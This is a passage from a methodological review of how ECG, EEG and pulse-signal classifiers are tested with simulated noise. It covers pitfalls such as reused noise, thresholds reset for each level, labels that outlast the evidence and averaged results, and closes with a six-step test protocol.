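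| Test recordings | Sensitivity | Specificity | Team's main explanation for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as training | 98.1% | 98.3% | – |
| Handheld recorder (CinC2017) | 79.8% | 91.1% | Noise |
| MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, first channel | 80.6% | 95.3% | Other abnormal rhythms |
| Long-Term AF Database, first channel | 70.4% | 84.8% | Other abnormal rhythms, unfamiliar leads |

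To support its explanation for the drop on the handheld recordings, the team added noise to ECGs at signal-to-noise ratios from 30 to −10 dB. Recorded muscle noise and motion artifacts had only a minor effect at 10 dB or above. The team concluded that this explained the drop. It also wrote that the program should suit practical use because 10 dB is easy to achieve.

These two conclusions are hard to reconcile. If real recordings usually reach 10 dB, and noise at that level does little harm, then noise doesn't explain a loss of 18 percentage points in sensitivity. Noise could still explain the loss if the handheld recordings were much noisier than 10 dB, but the team didn't measure how noisy they were.

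Another problem is that experts gave each handheld recording only one label: normal, atrial fibrillation, another rhythm, or noise. Hu and colleagues counted recordings labelled noise as not having atrial fibrillation, so these recordings could produce false alarms but never missed cases. Any noise that caused a missed case must therefore have been mild enough for the experts to recognise the fibrillation.

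Other abnormal rhythms are an obvious alternative explanation, because the handheld collection also contains them. The team blamed those rhythms for its results on the MIT-BIH recordings, where sensitivity was about the same.

The training data may also have caused some of the false alarms. To balance the two classes, the team added Gaussian noise to copies of recordings with persistent atrial fibrillation, but not to normal ones. Almost half of the fibrillation samples in the final training set were noisy copies. The network could have learned to treat this kind of noise as a sign of fibrillation, which would lower specificity on noisy normal recordings.

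The noise test shows that strong enough noise can worsen this detector's performance. To show that noise caused the performance loss on the handheld recordings, the team would have to measure the noise in those recordings and check whether simulated noise at the same levels causes the same loss.

### Direct comparisons on heart, muscle and pulse signals

*Investigating the Generalizability of ECG Noise Detection Across Diverse Data Sources* (Kalpande, Sahu and Lone, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison on ECGs, though its program detects noise rather than disease. The team trained the program on real noise and tested it on simulated noise, then did the reverse. One real collection came from 101 people giving short speeches, and the other from 15 people going about their daily lives. For the simulated collection, the team added MIT-BIH electrode motion and muscle noise to the whole Arrhythmia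 Database.

Almost all (97%) of the everyday windows were clean, so a program that labelled every window "clean" would have been 97% accurate. This imbalance made the trained program seem to do much better when it was trained on simulated noise and tested on real noise. The last column below corrects for this by giving the share of the always-"clean" program's errors that the trained program avoided.

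| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Always answering "clean" | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech (real) | Simulated | 80.8% | 60.3% | 52% |
| Everyday (real) | Simulated | 82.9% | 60.3% | 57% |
| Simulated | Speech (real) | 93.9% | 85.7% | 57% |
| Simulated | Everyday (real) | 98.9% | 96.7% | 67% |

By this measure, learning carried over about equally well in both directions. Some of the errors on simulated noise may be labelling mistakes. The team writes that it used levels of 24, 0 and −6 dB because the tall peaks of the QRS complexes are no longer visible at those levels. That can't be right for 24 dB, where *nst* adds only about 0.02 millivolts of noise to a QRS complex 1 millivolt high. If the three levels were equally common, windows at 24 dB made up 13% of the simulated set, and a program trained on real noise would reasonably classify many of them as clean.

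Noise that was present in the original recording and noise that was recorded separately and added later are similar enough that a program trained to recognise one can recognise the other. This does not establish whether they cause the same diagnostic errors.

In *Model Capacity and the Limits of Reconstruction Metrics*, Bindra and Panwar (2026) tested whether removing noise from recordings helps a second program interpret them. Cleaning forearm muscle recordings with simulated noise at −10 dB raised the accuracy of hand-gesture recognition by 7 to 16 percentage points. On real recordings from another collection, they showed only that cleaning did no meaningful harm. On unaltered clinical ECGs the gains were modest, and one of the larger diagnostic networks showed no supported gain. The real recordings were probably much cleaner than −10 dB, so the difference may come from the strength of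 the noise rather than from its being simulated.

Work on pulse signals has the same gap. *Photoplethysmograms* are pulse recordings made with a light sensor, as in many watches. *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (2026) takes artifacts from real recordings, including those from hand movement and a loose wristband, and adds them to simulated pulses. Earlier work checked that the simulated pulses have realistic shapes, but realistic shapes don't establish that a detector makes the same errors on them as on real pulses. *CardioFusion-AI* (2026) checked its signal processing on real recordings but compared its models only on synthetic data because, its developers say, no public dataset offers labelled ECG and pulse signals with separately controlled degrees of damage.

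*How Much Capacity Does EEG Denoising Need?* (2026) points out that EEG recordings with real artifacts generally have no clean version to compare with. Even the "clean" segments in the standard simulated benchmark are only those that passed quality checks.

None of these studies tests one disease classifier on both added and natural noise of the same measured strength. Until a study does, a performance loss in a noise test is best read as a warning about a possible weakness, and the size of the loss as a rough guess.

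### Noise the model has already met

Most ECG noise tests use the same three half-hour MIT-BIH recordings. In the standard benchmark that Bindra and Panwar rebuilt, each 1.4-second piece of training noise appears about 80 times, and each piece of test noise about 21 times. The training and test noise come from different halves of the recordings, but both halves were recorded in the same session with the same electrodes and recorder.

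A model trained on the test noise, or on very similar noise, will appear to lose less performance than it would on a new device. The type of error that noise usually causes in that model shrinks most, so the test overstates specificity if noise tends to cause false alarms and sensitivity if it tends to cause missed events.

Results on medical images give an idea of the size of this effect. In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) trained a network on corrupted images from 12 collections. Average AUROC on corrupted images rose by 9.2 points when training included the kinds of corruption used in the test, and by 4.0 points when the team left out the whole family under test, such as every kind of blur. For one collection of microscope images, the gains were 9.3 and 0.9 points. Leaving out a family also meant training on fewer kinds of corruption, which may account for part of the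 difference.

Reusing noise can also distort comparisons between models. In Bindra and Panwar's beat-by-beat test, the largest ECG network did worse than middle-sized ones, but it did best in a second test with longer stretches of ECG and mixed noise. Their experiments with smaller noise collections suggest that the lack of variety was one cause of the first result. Larger networks may have memorised the few pieces of noise they trained on.

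### Thresholds reset for each noise level

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90 on clean recordings, and its scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both groups. Noise then lowers every score by one standard deviation. At the original threshold, sensitivity falls to 0.61 and specificity rises to 0.99. If the tester picks a new threshold for the noisy recordings, both return to 0.90 and the results no longer show the failure.

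Resetting the threshold overstates sensitivity for a program that raises too few alarms and specificity for one that raises too many. If the tester also chooses the threshold using the test recordings, both figures tend to be too high because the threshold fits chance features of that sample.

Choosing one threshold in advance on separate noisy recordings is a legitimate remedy. Giving the program a different threshold for each noise level is a fault when the program cannot measure the noise. *TRACE* avoids this by using the thresholds set on clean recordings at every noise level.

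### Labels that outlast the evidence

A corrupted ECG keeps its original label even when the noise has hidden every sign of the disease. Suppose researchers add noise to 100 abnormal ECGs and experts can still read 70 of them. A program that flags 63 of those 70 and 6 of the other 30 has a sensitivity of 0.69 over all the recordings and 0.90 over the readable ones.

Both figures are useful. The first estimates how many patients the program would miss, but quoted alone it understates the program's skill. The second measures how well the program uses the information that is left, without showing how many patients it would miss.

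For normal recordings, the bias depends on how the program handles an unreadable trace. If it raises no alarm, the trace counts as a correct negative, which overstates the program's ability to recognise a normal heart. If it raises an alarm, the trace counts as a false positive, although a careful doctor might also have asked for another recording.

This problem affects labels that doctors took from the ECG itself. The Yale team's labels came from ultrasound, so they remain true however noisy the ECG is. Some labels are doubtful even before anyone adds noise. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* describes a search for training examples of asystole, in which the heart has no electrical activity. The team kept only 45 of 92 labelled segments, because many of the others looked more like a very slow rhythm.

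### Disturbances tested one at a time

A patient who moves may produce muscle noise, electrode motion and baseline wander at the same time. But *TRACE* tested its corruptions separately, and Mohammadi and Zarei left most combinations for later work.

Combined noise is stronger than noise from a single source. The three disturbances in *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework* are each set to a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. If they occurred together and were independent, the ratio would fall to about 5 dB.

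Two disturbances together can also reduce sensitivity by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a program has a sensitivity of 0.90, and each disturbance lowers the scores of ill patients by 0.6 standard deviations. Either one alone reduces sensitivity to 0.75, a loss of 0.15, but both together reduce it to 0.53, a loss of 0.37. The first disturbance leaves more ill patients with scores just above the threshold, so the second pushes more of them below it.

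Testing two disturbances separately will therefore usually overstate sensitivity if both lower the scores, and overstate specificity if both raise them. Disturbances can also offset each other. For example, a narrower recording filter is one of the 36 corruptions in the seizure study, but it would remove much of the random noise that multiplied EventNet's false alarms.

### Averages over noise levels

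Many benchmarks, including *MedMNIST-C*, average a model's errors over several strengths of corruption. That can hide a sudden collapse. The table shows how much F1 the seizure detector EEGNet lost on the Temple University recordings when Mohammadi and Zarei added random noise:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | 50 dB | 20 dB | 5 dB | 2 dB | 0 dB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of F1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

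The average loss of 0.25 is far from the loss at any of the five levels. It also depends on which levels the tester includes, and would be 0.31 without the harmless 50 dB level. An average makes sensitivity and specificity look too low for a quiet clinic and too high for a noisy one. It can also cancel opposite failures, if the program reports far too many detections at one level and stops reporting any at another.

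The best software can also change with the level. In Bindra and Panwar's gesture test, software that restored the waveform more accurately also improved recognition by simple classifiers at −10 and 0 dB, but at 10 dB more accurate restoration was associated with worse recognition.

The same stated level can mean very different amounts of noise. In the defibrillator study, the median signal strength was 0.245 millivolts for a normal rhythm and 0.0055 millivolts for asystole, when the heart has stopped. A tester who scaled the noise to each recording would add about 45 times less to asystole than to a normal rhythm, although a rescuer's chest compressions are no gentler during asystole. Such a test could overstate how reliably a program recognises asystole in noisy recordings.

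### A test protocol

The following order guards against these faults. The defibrillator study follows much of it, which makes it a useful example.

1. **Split the patients and the noise sources.** All the recordings from one person belong in the same group (training, validation or test), and so does all the noise from one person or device. The defibrillator team trained on public databases and tested on 464 people from a manufacturer's collection. It also had recordings of chest compressions on 40 patients, and used 32 for training, four for validation and four for testing. It could split the MIT-BIH noise only by time, which is weaker. If a noise source is too small to divide, the tester should save it for the final test.

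2. **Fix the threshold before looking at the test results.** The developer chooses it on validation recordings, either clean ones or a mixture that resembles the intended use, and then keeps it for every kind and level of noise. A program that adjusts its own threshold may do so in the test, provided it uses only information that it would have in practice.

3. **Corrupt the recording before any preprocessing.** *Chaotic Dynamics-Regulated Topological Learning for Patient-Specific Preictal State Identification* (2026), a study of EEG patterns that precede seizures, added noise after rescaling each window and found that accuracy stayed near 0.95. That test couldn't reveal whether noise upsets the rescaling itself, which is what silenced two of the seizure detectors. *DeepArrhythmia* recalculates its measurements and redraws its ECG image from the corrupted trace, which is better, though it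 keeps the beat positions from the clean one. A full test repeats the beat detection too. It should include combinations of disturbances, and the report should state how the tester calculated the signal-to-noise ratio.

4. **Report sensitivity and specificity for each class and noise level, with intervals.** The defibrillator team ran its test with 15 different divisions of the training data, and specificity for normal rhythm stayed between 99.2% and 99.4%. That range reflects changes in training, not the choice of test patients. There were 169 people with a normal rhythm, and if the program were right about 168 of them, the Wilson interval would run from 96.7% to 99.9%. The American Heart Association sets separate targets for five groups of rhythms, but the team could judge only two, both of them specificities. Presumably it had too few patients in the other groups, which included 41 people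 with ventricular fibrillation and nine with asystole. The program met those two targets when the compression artifact was as strong as the ECG (0 dB), but not at −3 dB.

5. **Count the recordings that the program declines to classify.** The defibrillator program left 1.1% to 1.5% of segments undecided at 0 dB, and the team kept them in its totals. By contrast, the team reports that a commercial program called cprINSIGHT gives no decision in about 30% of analyses, and that its published performance covers only the rest. The tester should give the number of undecided recordings separately for people with and without the disease. For labels that come from the ECG, experts should also read a sample of the corrupted traces without seeing the originals.

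6. **Check the prediction on natural noise.** The tester measures the noise in recordings from the intended device, using the same definition as in the simulation, and writes down the sensitivity and specificity that the simulation predicts for those levels. The true diagnosis has to come from another source, such as an ultrasound or a second, cleaner ECG recorded at the same time. A second ECG has the further advantage that the program can analyse both traces of the same heartbeats, so differences between patients can't explain the loss. If the results still fall well outside the predicted range, the simulation has left out something about the device or its wearers, and the tester shouldn't use it to predict performance at other noise levels.
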